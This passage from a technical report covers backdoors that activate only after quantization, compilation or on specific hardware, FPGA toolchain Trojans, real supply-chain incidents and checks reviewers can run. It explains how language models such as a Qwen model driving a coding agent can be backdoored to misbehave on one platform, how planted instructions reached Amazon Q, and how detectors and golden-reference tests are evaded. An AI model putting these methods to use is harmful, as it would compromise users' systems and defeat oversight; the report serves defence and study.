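QuRA's attacker has to get malicious code into the quantization tool. A model supplier can get a similar result with an unmodified quantizer, because many weights round to the same integer. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, give the example of 10.8 and 11.2, which both become 11. An attacker can adjust a weight within the range that rounds to the same integer, which changes the original network but not the quantized one.

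In one demonstrated attack, the attacker first trains a network with an ordinary backdoor. The attacker then retrains it until the backdoor stops working at full precision, while limiting how far the weights can move so that the backdoor still works in the quantized version.

In a variation on the stop-sign example, rounding changes the network's answer. Suppose the yellow square raises 100 inputs to 20, instead of a single input, and the "right of way" weight on each is 3.6. Those inputs add 3.6 × 20 × 100 = 7,200 to the "right of way" total. If the "stop" total is 7,500, the original network answers correctly. The quantizer rounds each 3.6 up to 4, which raises the contribution to 8,000, and the network answers "right of way". On a sign without the square, where each input is 1, rounding adds only 40.

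Ma and colleagues tested three network designs on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They converted the networks with TensorFlow Lite, Google's tool for phones and small devices, and repeated the attack with PyTorch Mobile. None of the original networks responded to the trigger, but the 8-bit versions gave the attacker's answer to triggered inputs close to 100% of the time. Four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, found no backdoor in the original networks, and two also missed it in the 8-bit versions.

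When Ma and colleagues reported the attack, Google's team confirmed that changing TensorFlow Lite could not prevent it, because the attack results from quantization itself rather than a software fault.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that even a small change to the quantizer, such as a different rounding rule, can stop the attack from working. The attacker therefore has to know which tool the victim will use and prepare the weights for it. Ma and colleagues tested five configurations of the two tools, but not Xilinx's toolchain, which uses power-of-two steps.

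*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) reports backdoor success rates of 96% to 100% on CIFAR-10 when the victim quantizes the model to four bits, compared with 9% to 29% at full precision. Chance would give about 10% with ten classes, so a rate of 29% might make a tester look more closely. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports rates above 90% at eight bits in a repeat of the experiment.

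Of the attacks that use untampered tools, this is the most worrying for embedded accelerators, because some accelerators, such as Google's Edge TPU, accept only integers. Their owners can't avoid the conversion to integers that activates the backdoor.

### The order of addition changes the answer

Compilers can also activate a dormant backdoor without quantizing the network. They rearrange its arithmetic to make it faster, and the order of floating-point additions can affect the result.

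A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven decimal digits of precision. It can represent 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and so does adding another 1. If the machine adds the two ones together first, it gets 16,777,218.

It is easy to find real graphics processors (GPUs) that give different results for the same sum. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) squared 10,000 copies of 0.01 and added the squares, which should give exactly 1. Nvidia's A100 gave 0.99999994 and its H100 gave 0.99999905, because the two GPUs divide the sum into different groups.

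Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example of what a compiler does. It can replace the calculation

((0.1·x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

with 0.1·x + 0.2, which is the same in exact arithmetic and takes fewer steps. In floating-point arithmetic, the two can differ in the last digit. When they compared three ordinary networks before and after compilation, the outputs differed by between a millionth and a million-millionth. On 100 test images per network, the class never changed.

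### From a tiny difference to a wrong answer

Their attack, DcL-BD, uses a difference of that size to change the model's output. The attacker supplies only the model, which is compiled with the official compiler. The attack needs a place in the network where the trigger produces slightly different values before and after compilation.

Suppose that when the trigger is present, a value in the first layer is 4.999999 in the original network and 5.000001 in the compiled one. On clean images, the value is about 3. The attacker changes the layer's bias so that the network subtracts 5 from this value. The network then applies its activation function, which typically sets negative numbers to zero.

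| Image and network | Value | After subtracting 5 | After activation | Multiplied by a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, compiled | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered, original | 4.999999 | −0.000001 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered, compiled | 5.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 |

Only the last combination leaves a signal that later layers can amplify as much as the attacker wants. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained the rest of the network to give the attacker's answer in that case and the correct answer in the other three. Without the bias adjustment, the trigger worked about 66% of the time both before and after compilation, so a tester could have found the backdoor in the original model.

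The attack was tested on six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. Before compilation, the trigger succeeded about as often as chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the models much the same scores as clean ones. After compilation, the trigger succeeded 100% of the time according to the abstract, but the detailed results range from 96.6% to 100%, with every figure below 99% coming from one network. The original and compiled versions agreed on at least 99.9% of clean images.

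In some of the models, the backdoor also worked with compilers the attacker had not targeted, but the attacker could prevent this. In one version, the backdoor succeeded 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU and no more often than chance in the other five set-ups, so a reviewer who compiled the model with a different tool or for a different machine would have missed it.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also found triggers in 31 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public model library, although nobody had prepared those models for an attack. They adjusted images until a model's two highest scores were almost equal, then kept the images that the model classified differently after compilation. In those images, they replaced pixels with random values for as long as compilation still changed the class at least 80% of the time.

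The size of the triggers makes this result less alarming. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of an image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who controls that much of an image has easier ways to fool a classifier. Still, the result shows that a compiler can change an ordinary model's answers in a way that tests on a few normal images will not reveal.

All of this happened on ordinary processors and GPUs. An embedded accelerator that works in 8-bit integers avoids the main source of the differences, because integer addition gives the same total in any order, provided the register is wide enough. The accelerator still has to scale its totals back down, and two tools might round differently at that step. DcL-BD also worked better at 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point precision than at 64-bit, as one would expect of an attack that relies on rounding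 errors. It is therefore a bigger concern for accelerators that use 16-bit floating-point numbers than for integer-only ones.

Compiling a language model can also activate a backdoor. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared four models of one to three billion parameters for this attack, which succeeded about 90% of the time on average.

### The same file on two machines

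If chips add numbers in different orders, the chip itself can act as the trigger. Möller and colleagues picked an image, altered a network until its two highest scores for that image were almost tied, and then made further small changes until two GPUs gave different answers. One type of change only reordered the weights, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. On one network, adding this reordering raised the success rate from 56% to 90%.

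The average success rate was at least 94% for every network and GPU, except for one pair of set-ups whose results were bit-for-bit identical. But the attacker has to choose each image in advance, as in Clements and Lao's early hardware Trojan, so the method is far less useful to an attacker than a patch that works on any stop sign. The method also became ineffective with more than four images in one model.

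*FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) removes the need for a chosen input. The altered language model misbehaves on one type of machine whatever the user types, and behaves normally elsewhere. The targets included Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and server processors from Amazon and Alibaba. In one test, the model wrote code with exploitable security holes only on the target platform.

In *Weight2Shell*, a demonstration from November 2026, researchers at the security company CertiK typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, a coding agent that they had connected to a Qwen language model. The calculator program opened when the model ran on a Mac, but the agent just replied politely when the model ran on an Nvidia A100. The two sets of weights had identical cryptographic fingerprints, and the model's calculations included no check of which machine it was on.

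This time the cause was how the machines handled very small numbers, not the order of addition. The model used a 16-bit format in which the smallest ordinary positive number is 2⁻¹²⁶. The format can also represent some smaller numbers, called subnormals, with fewer digits. When CertiK's researchers doubled 2⁻¹³⁰, the A100 gave the correct answer, 2⁻¹²⁹, and the Mac gave zero. They repeated this with 4,096 positive and negative values, and the Mac gave zero every time.

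According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), the attack trains a part of the network, called a gate, whose effect depends on whether the hardware preserves such tiny values. CertiK first trained the model to request the calculator and then trained the gate to suppress that request, so the dangerous behaviour is always present in the weights. The A100 computes the tiny values correctly, so the gate works and the user gets a greeting. On the Mac, the gate's values become zero and nothing suppresses the request.

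The greeting opened a program only because Codex had permission to run commands. A Mac is also not an embedded accelerator, and accelerators that use only integers have no subnormals. But chips with floating-point units often treat subnormals as zero to save circuitry, and a developer may well test a model on a large GPU before installing it on such a chip. If the fingerprints match, the developer tested the right file, but the device may still compute something different from it.

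### A generator that builds the Trojan into the circuit

An attacker who compromises the toolchain that generates an accelerator can control the hardware without access to a foundry or a licensed core. FINN converts a trained network into C++ code for each layer, and Xilinx's design software turns that code into a circuit. *FINN-Tro* inserts its Trojan when FINN writes the C++ for the last layer, leaving the model and its weights unchanged.

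The attacker could be a rogue employee or someone who tampered with one component of the customer's FINN installation. Neither needs the training data or the model, because the altered tool adds the Trojan to whatever network the customer converts. But the attacker must choose the affected classes by number, and may not know what class 3, for example, stands for in a particular customer's product.

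*FINN-Tro* reports six versions of the Trojan, combining three payloads with two kinds of counter. One payload forces the answer "3", another swaps two classes' scores, and the third lowers the score for class 3 so far that the network almost never predicts it. One counter activates the payload on every fifth image, while the other activates it on the fifth image and leaves it on.

As an earlier section showed, forcing the answer "3" on every fifth digit lowers accuracy about a fifth as much as forcing it on every digit. The same rule works for the other payloads and for CIFAR-10. Each prediction below is the clean accuracy (92.96% on the digits and 84.19% on CIFAR-10) minus a fifth of the accuracy lost when the payload is always on.

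| Payload and images | Accuracy, always on | Every fifth image, predicted | Every fifth image, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force "3", digits | 10.12% | 76.39% | 76.20% |
| Force class 3, CIFAR-10 | 10.00% | 69.35% | 69.80% |
| Swap two scores, digits | 74.74% | 89.32% | 89.67% |
| Swap two scores, CIFAR-10 | 68.97% | 81.15% | 81.38% |
| Suppress "3", digits | 84.33% | 91.23% | 91.43% |
| Suppress class 3, CIFAR-10 | 78.84% | 83.12% | 83.29% |

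Every prediction is within half a percentage point of the measured value, so swapping two scores on every hundredth digit should lower accuracy by only about 0.18 points.

The circuit is easier to notice than the loss of accuracy would be. The ranges below cover all six versions.

| | Digits, clean | Digits, with Trojan | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, with Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUTs | 13,743 | 14,593–14,665 | 25,465 | 25,676–26,100 |
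| Flip-flops | 20,012 | 21,444–21,510 | 31,599 | 32,285–32,855 |
| Power (W) | 1.642 | 1.633–1.640 | 2.085 | 2.074–2.088 |
| Time for 1,000 images (ms) | 1.356 | 1.357–1.405 | 501.2 | 501.2–509.0 |

On the digit network, the Trojan added up to 922 LUTs (6.7%) and made inference take up to 3.6% longer. Its LUT count is about ten times what Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan seems to have needed, partly because this one has to collect all ten scores before it can change any. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, it added at most 2.5% in LUTs and 1.6% in inference time.

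Power measurements don't help a reviewer find the Trojan. All six infected digit designs drew less power than the clean one. The Trojan cannot have caused that drop, so it must come from how the design software laid out each circuit. The paper says that power stayed within 9 milliwatts of the clean designs, but its figures include a drop of 11 milliwatts. LUT counts also vary with layout. The permanent version of the "force 3" Trojan used four more LUTs than the periodic version on the digit network and 424 more on the CIFAR-10 network, although the two versions differ only in their counters.

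Even a 6.7% increase is hard to recognize without a clean design for comparison. FINN generates a new accelerator for each network, so a customer whose copy of the tool is infected has only infected designs. The generated C++ code is clearer evidence because it contains the counter and the altered scores in readable form. But the tool passes that code directly to the next program, and a customer has no particular reason to open it.

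### Why FINN's own check misses it

At selected steps of the conversion, FINN can simulate the design on one input and compare the result with a golden reference, which is the original network's output for that input. This catches ordinary conversion mistakes, such as a layer with the wrong weights, because they tend to make the output wrong for almost any input.

The Trojan passes this check because its payload activates only on the fifth input. The tool resets the design before each check, which sets the Trojan's counter to zero, and the check's single input raises it only to one. A customer could therefore repeat the check with a thousand different images and get the right answer every time. The finished chip is not reset between images, so the Trojan would produce the chip's fifth answer.

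Some of FINN's checks also miss the Trojan because they compare versions of the network before the tool generates any C++ for the hardware, when the Trojan does not exist yet.

Simulating five images in a row without a reset would have exposed the version that forces every fifth answer to "3", unless the fifth image was a "3". However, *FINN-Tro* points out that an attacker could use a larger number than five with almost no extra circuitry, and each extra bit in the counter doubles the number of images that a simulation would need.

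## Has any of this happened outside the laboratory?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a Trojan in a deployed deep-learning accelerator. Researchers carried out all the attacks in the earlier sections, in software, in simulation or on their own boards. Amgain and colleagues concede a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" for accelerators. They still call the threat they describe realistic, partly because of "silicon backdoors" in military-grade FPGAs and secure boot modules (the circuits that check a device's software as it starts).

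The confirmed attacks are limited precedents for trojans in deep-learning accelerators. Most targeted machine-learning software, and nearly all stole data or computing power without interfering with the models.

### The military FPGA

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA sold for military and other uses. (A backdoor here means a hidden way into a chip, not a hidden behaviour of a network.) They sent commands through the chip's test port while measuring its power consumption, and found undocumented functions and the secret key that unlocked them. They said an attacker with the key could read the supposedly protected configuration, change it, or permanently damage the chip.

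The dispute was mainly about what the functions were for. Skorobogatov and Woods said the manufacturer had deliberately added the backdoor. Some press reports blamed China, though the researchers had offered no evidence of Chinese involvement. Robert Graham of Errata Security replied that the backdoor was probably a debugging feature, which chip makers often leave in. Microsemi, which owned the design by then, denied having designed any way around its customers' security. It said the researchers were describing an internal test facility that was disabled in shipped chips, and that customers could choose a setting to block it completely. It also said it could not confirm or deny the findings without more technical details.

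Graham's explanation seems more likely, since a factory needs some way to test its chips. The chip's owner is at risk either way, because anyone with the key and access to the port could rewrite the circuit, including an accelerator running on it. But nobody has reported an attack that used this route. The case shows that military customers can unknowingly receive a chip with undocumented access, but it doesn't show that an enemy planted that access.

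### Bloomberg's server boards

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* alleged that Chinese operatives had got factories to add tiny chips to server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The story relied on 17 unnamed sources. A second article in 2021 extended the allegations.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting but has never produced one of the altered boards.

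Basu Roy, Bhargava and colleagues (2023), in *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans*, call the story "a notable example of a Hardware Trojan", though they add that it met with scepticism. The story is only an allegation, but they are right that such an attack is possible. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a two-dollar chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall and used it to gain control of the firewall, with about $200 of equipment. But if so many companies had received altered boards, one would expect at least one to have turned up by now.

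The evidence for tampering in transit is better. A 2010 US National Security Agency document, leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014, describes staff intercepting shipments of servers and routers, adding implants and sending the equipment on to its buyers. Such tampering requires no help from the manufacturer, and factory tests would not find it.

### China's questions about the H20

The allegation closest to this subject concerns an AI accelerator for data centres rather than embedded devices. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's chips already had the technology for location tracking and remote shutdown. Its announcement contained no technical evidence.

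Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. It later added that they have no kill switches or spyware either, and that building them in would help hackers. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and Nvidia wanted to sell its own. The suspicion had some basis, because American legislators had proposed that exported chips should be able to verify their location. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing software that could help verify a chip's location. It said that customers would choose whether to install the software, and that the software could not shut down a chip. An optional program like this is not a Trojan, and it does not support the claim that the H20 contained one. The regulator had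 not alleged that the chip gave wrong answers.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Accidental flaws often appear alongside these cases as though they were Trojans. One example is Thrangrycat, a design mistake in Cisco's secure boot hardware that Red Balloon Security disclosed in 2019. The hardware relied on an FPGA whose bitstream sat unprotected in memory, so an attacker who already had full control of a router could change the bitstream and disable the secure boot check. Amgain and colleagues cite the flaw (as "Thangrycat") as an industry warning about opaque compilation, but it did not involve the compiler. It is still relevant to accelerators on FPGAs because it shows that an attacker can tamper with a bitstream in a commercial product after delivery.

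A more recent example is GPUHammer, a Rowhammer attack on graphics memory. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, the attack worked on an Nvidia RTX A6000's memory and flipped a bit in the exponent of a model's weight. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that a single flip cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

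The position of the bit explains the size of the effect. In the 32-bit format that HAMLOCK uses, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which outweighs everything else in the sum. One flip can change an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps. This makes integer-only accelerators much less vulnerable to this kind of collapse, but not to the carefully chosen flips described earlier. An owner would also notice a model that had stopped working.

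### Confirmed attacks on machine-learning software

Attackers have repeatedly put malicious code into the software that developers use to build and run neural networks. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyTorch's nightly (daily test) builds needed a package of the same name from PyTorch's own server, but the installer gave priority to the public library. For about five days, people who installed the nightly build on Linux got the malicious package instead.

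When a program loaded the package's main module, the package collected the computer's name, environment variables (which often contain passwords), access keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. It did not alter any neural networks, and PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected.

The Ultralytics attack of December 2024 came closer to embedded devices. Ultralytics publishes the YOLO object detectors, which developers often install on cameras and small robots. The attacker exploited a weakness in the project's automated build process by putting commands in the name of a code branch. The published source code was clean, but two releases on PyPI contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Two more malicious releases followed a few days later, apparently published with a stolen access token.

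Part of the malicious code was in the file that defines the YOLO model, where it checked what kind of computer it was running on and then downloaded the miner. The attacker could have used the same access to change how the detector worked. The miner was noticed quickly because it kept processors busy, but a few lines that made the detector ignore one kind of object might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

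Later cases followed a similar pattern:

- In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that connected to an outside computer as soon as somebody loaded them. They used Python's pickle format, which can hold program code as well as weights. Amgain and colleagues describe code exploits on Hugging Face as easy to detect, but the site's scanner had missed these two.
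- In July 2025 somebody got a malicious instruction into a release of Amazon's Q coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a formatting mistake stopped it from running. This attack did aim to change what an AI system did, through its instructions rather than its weights.
- In March 2026 two releases of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, contained code that stole passwords and access keys. The maintainers traced the breach to a compromised security scanner in their own build process.

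The clearest confirmed case of interference with models themselves came from an insider. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training, and that its commercial models were not affected. Nobody has suggested that the intern hid a trigger in a finished product.

Compromised compilers have also reached the public. In 2015 many iPhone developers in China downloaded a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's development software, from file-sharing sites because the official download was slow. The copy, known as XcodeGhost, added code to every app they built, and some of those apps passed Apple's review and reached its App Store. No comparable case involving a neural-network compiler is publicly known.

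In another demonstration, researchers showed that a software flaw can be enough to change a model. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes a flaw in Nvidia's NemoClaw, which Nvidia has since fixed, that let researchers reach Ollama, a program for running language models, and make lasting changes to a model's behaviour.

### Changing a model through the server around it

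In October 2026, Eclypsium, a company that sells security products for hardware and firmware, changed a model's weights in a server's memory. According to its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium worked with Nvidia and used an Nvidia platform. In one demonstration, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, according to 何's Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (2026), it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack could take less than a minute, and users would see nothing unusual.

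It works because a server normally checks a model's file before loading it but does not keep checking the copy in memory. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's report as calling this an "integrity gap" between the file that was loaded and the model that is producing the answers. The programmable Trojan of Warnecke and colleagues exploits the same gap from inside the accelerator.

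The attack has demanding conditions. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, explains that the attacker needs access to either a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that can read and change the server's memory, or the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets staff manage the server remotely. (Xilinx's accelerator, also called a DPU, is unrelated.) Certain protections also have to be switched off. Nvidia replied that strong memory-access protections block this route, which is compatible with Eclypsium's view, reported by Kalaycı, that such controls depend on how the owner configures them. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

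An attacker may not need either component. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers.

Some management controllers, though, can be reached from the internet. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from several large manufacturers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that runZero's scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet. That count covers controllers of all kinds, and many of them may have no exploitable flaw or belong to servers that run no AI. In September a further disclosure, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), described critical flaws in OpenBMC, open-source software for such controllers, including ways to bypass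 the login.

Cameras and cars' driver-assistance units have little of this equipment. They typically have neither a server's management controller nor a separate network processor, and the reports describe no test on an embedded device. But embedded devices have the same gap between checking a file and using it. After a device had checked its model file, an attacker who had taken over the main processor could change the weights in the memory that processor shares with the accelerator, unless the chip restricted access to that part of memory. Restarting the device would normally reload the clean weights, so the attacker would have to repeat the change after each restart.

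### Which route would an attacker choose?

The incidents show roughly what an attacker needs for each route. The cost column below is a ranking based on the cases in this report, because most of these attacks have no measured cost.

| Route | Access needed | Cost | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software package | A maintainer's account, a weak build process or an unclaimed name | Low | High; many people can inspect the same public file |
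| Altered model | An account on a model library, or a place among the suppliers | Low to moderate | Moderate; the file remains available for comparison |
| Malicious toolchain | The vendor's build system or the customer's copy | Moderate | Moderate; converted models and generated code remain on disk |
| Weights changed in memory | Control of the main processor or, in a server, the management hardware | Moderate, given a usable flaw | Lower after a restart, though the break-in may leave records |
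| Part added to a circuit board | The board factory, or the device in transit | Cheap parts, expensive access | Moderate; anyone with a clean board can compare the two |
| Altered IP core or chip design | The design files before manufacture | High | Low at first, but every chip keeps the evidence |
| Altered layout at a foundry | The finished layout and the production line | Very high | Low at first, but every chip keeps the evidence |

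Software is the obvious choice for an attacker who wants quick results. Someone who uploads a malicious package can have victims the same day and lose little more than an account when the repository removes it. Someone who plants a Trojan in a chip may wait years for the product to reach the intended target, and the product might be cancelled or use another supplier's part. The attacker also cannot recall the chips once they ship. A supplier caught planting a Trojan would probably lose its business, although a rogue employee, or a government pressuring the supplier, has less to lose.

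An attacker has more reason to use a hardware trojan when the target checks the model file, and states have shown that they will make the effort to tamper with hardware. In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded after Israel had arranged for the group to buy devices with explosives hidden in the batteries. The operation, which did not involve neural networks, took years to prepare, and the buyers' checks missed the explosives.

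### Why the lack of discoveries proves little

How much comfort a buyer can take from the lack of confirmed cases depends on how likely anybody would have been to find one. Let p be the buyer's initial estimate of the chance that a Trojan exists in some deployed accelerator, and d the chance that somebody would have found and published it by now. After no discovery, the estimate should fall to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

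Suppose p is 10%. If d is 90%, the estimate falls to about 1.1%. If d is only 10%, it barely falls, to 9.1%. Nobody knows the value of d, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

A Trojan in the field would be hard to detect mainly because its wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes. Even a clean network misreads some signs, so an investigator who found that a car had misread a stop sign would have little reason to suspect the chip. Amgain and colleagues argue that a failure that appeared only after months of use, or only in certain weather, would look like a random hardware glitch.

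Few people are looking for these Trojans. Inspecting the inside of a finished chip usually destroys it, and requires a golden reference that shows what should be there. A programmable Trojan may also be dormant in nearly every chip that carries it. A company that found one might not disclose it unless the law required it to.

The software record has a similar bias. Most of the malicious packages described above were found because they did things that security tools and users watch for, such as contacting strange servers or overloading processors. A package that only changed 30 weights would do neither. The absence of such cases may mean that nobody has tried this, or that the usual checks don't detect it.

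Flaws in public code can go unnoticed for years. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes one in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. That flaw was accidental, but deliberate backdoors can be just as hard to see. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found one in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux, after noticing that remote logins took about half a second too long. The Trojan of Warnecke and colleagues adds no clock cycles, so it would not cause such a delay.

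Still, the lack of discoveries is stronger evidence against some Trojans than others. If a popular camera gave a wrong answer on every fifth image, customers would complain and somebody would eventually trace the fault. Crude, constantly active Trojans are therefore probably uncommon in mass-market devices. A Trojan triggered only by one patch on a few chosen cars could easily have gone unnoticed. Or perhaps nobody has bothered to build one, since stealing a password is much easier.

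## What can a reviewer check in the model files and the toolchain?

If a tool quietly altered a model, a reviewer would have to find the change in the files, either by comparing them with files from another source or by working out what they compute. The tool would produce no unusual network traffic.

### Recording where everything came from

For any comparison, the reviewer needs a record of what went into the converted model. The record should give the version, source and hash of the model, the compiler and every library the compiler loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The record should also include the settings and the calibration data. The calibration data are easy to forget, but they help set the quantization steps. Someone who repeats the conversion with different calibration photographs may get different integers throughout and be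 unable to tell whether an attacker or the photographs caused the difference.

Under SLSA, a framework for provenance records, the build service writes and signs the record, so a developer can't easily fake it. A record of sources would have revealed that the torchtriton package came from the public library instead of PyTorch's own server.

The record shows which tool ran but not what it did. Clifford and colleagues argue that it is usually impossible to prove that a compiled program performs the same computation as the original.

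### What a signature proves

A supplier signs a file by combining the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool that does this for models. The tool signs a list of file hashes because a large model can consist of many files.

A valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since somebody with access to the key signed it. The model may still contain a trojan, whether or not the signer knew about it. Clifford and colleagues write that the buyer still has to trust the signer's whole supply chain. In the Ultralytics attack, the project's own build process published the malicious releases, so an automatic signature from that process would have been valid. Models with matching hashes can also behave differently, as CertiK demonstrated on a Mac and an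 Nvidia GPU.

### A signed model and a tampered compiler

Suppose a carmaker downloads the three-class traffic-sign model from the first section with a valid supplier signature, then compiles it with a tampered tool that raises one "right of way" weight from 15 to 127. The carmaker's build server signs the compiled file, and each car checks that signature before loading the file. Both signatures are valid, but the car still classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as right of way.

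Another tampered tool might leave the weights alone and add a trigger check, as ImpNet does.

| Check | Tool that alters a weight | Tool that adds a trigger check |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on both files | Misses it | Misses it |
| Comparing answers on ordinary images | Misses it | Misses it |
| Comparing exact totals on ordinary images | Finds it | Misses it |
| Comparing the stored weights | Finds it | Misses it |
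| Listing the operations in the compiled file | Misses it | Finds it, if the file is readable |
| Recompiling with a clean copy of the tool | Finds it | Finds it |

On a plain stop sign, "stop" still scores higher than "right of way", 530 to 327, so the answer doesn't change. But the "right of way" total should be 215, and rounding can't explain a difference that large in integer sums. ImpNet's addition doesn't change even the exact totals until its trigger appears.

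### Rebuilding on a separate machine

Recompiling is a strong check only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same output, bit for bit. Several people can then build the software on separate machines and compare hashes, and an attacker would have to compromise every machine to avoid detection. The published source code in the Ultralytics case was clean, so a rebuild would have exposed the extra code in the releases.

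A reviewer should ideally rebuild the compiler from its source and then recompile the model with it. If the vendor's compiler is closed-source, the reviewer can only recompile the model. Doing this with a fresh copy of the compiler on another machine and comparing the outputs would expose tampering with the carmaker's own copy. But if the attacker had tampered with the compiler at the vendor, both copies would add the same backdoor and the outputs would match.

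Dates, file paths and the order of parallel tasks can make untampered builds differ, and developers know how to remove these differences. Neural-network compilers add a difference that is harder to remove. Many of them time several versions of each operation on the machine and keep the fastest, so a small variation in timing can lead to a different program. Saving the choices from the first run and reusing them prevents this, if the tool allows it. If the file format is undocumented, as with Xilinx's Vitis AI, the reviewer may also be unable to tell whether the bytes that differ hold a date or a weight.

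Rebuilding a compiler from clean source does not defeat Ken Thompson's attack, in which the malicious compiler adds its backdoor to every new copy of itself. In 2005 David A. Wheeler described a test for this called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second, unrelated compiler:

1. The reviewer uses the second compiler to build the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting program differs from the suspect's own file, because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave the same way.
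2. The reviewer uses this new program to compile the same source code again.
3. The reviewer compares the result with the suspect compiler's file, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler has no backdoor and its builds are reproducible, the rebuilt file is identical to the original. If it contains Thompson's backdoor, the rebuilt file lacks the backdoor, so the two differ. The test fails if both compilers contain the same backdoor. It also requires the suspect compiler's source code, so it can't be used on closed vendor tools.

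TVM does not compile itself, so a reviewer would apply the test to the C++ compiler that builds TVM. The test would not expose ImpNet, which is a change to TVM's source code. Clifford and colleagues say that only reading the source line by line would find it, because automatic tools detect programming errors and the added code contains none.

### Comparing outputs

Comparing the outputs of the original and compiled models on the same images is the easiest check, and it catches many accidental faults. *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) points out that a compiler can change a model's outputs without causing a crash or error message.

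If 10,000 randomly chosen images produce no disagreement, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the two versions disagree on fewer than about three in 10,000 images of that kind. An image with the attacker's trigger is not of that kind, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether there is a backdoor. Chen and colleagues, whose DcL-BD attack relies on rounding differences, therefore distinguish between agreement on every possible input and agreement on the inputs somebody has tried, which compilers routinely achieve.

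Comparing scores detects smaller changes than comparing answers, but with floating-point numbers the reviewer has to decide how large a difference to accept. Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, explain that the differences that arise without tampering depend on the hardware, the code for each operation and the shape of the data. A threshold loose enough to allow these differences will also allow the tiny ones that DcL-BD uses.

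Another method is metamorphic testing, in which a reviewer rewrites a model in ways that should not affect its output, compiles each version and checks that the outputs agree. Clifford and colleagues note that a malicious compiler would add the same backdoor to every version, so the outputs would still agree.

### Looking for extra operations

A reviewer who can read the compiled model can look for operations that the original model lacks. VGG-16, for example, has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and nothing in its published design compares pixels with each other. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) calls checking a purchased model against such a design "relatively straightforward".

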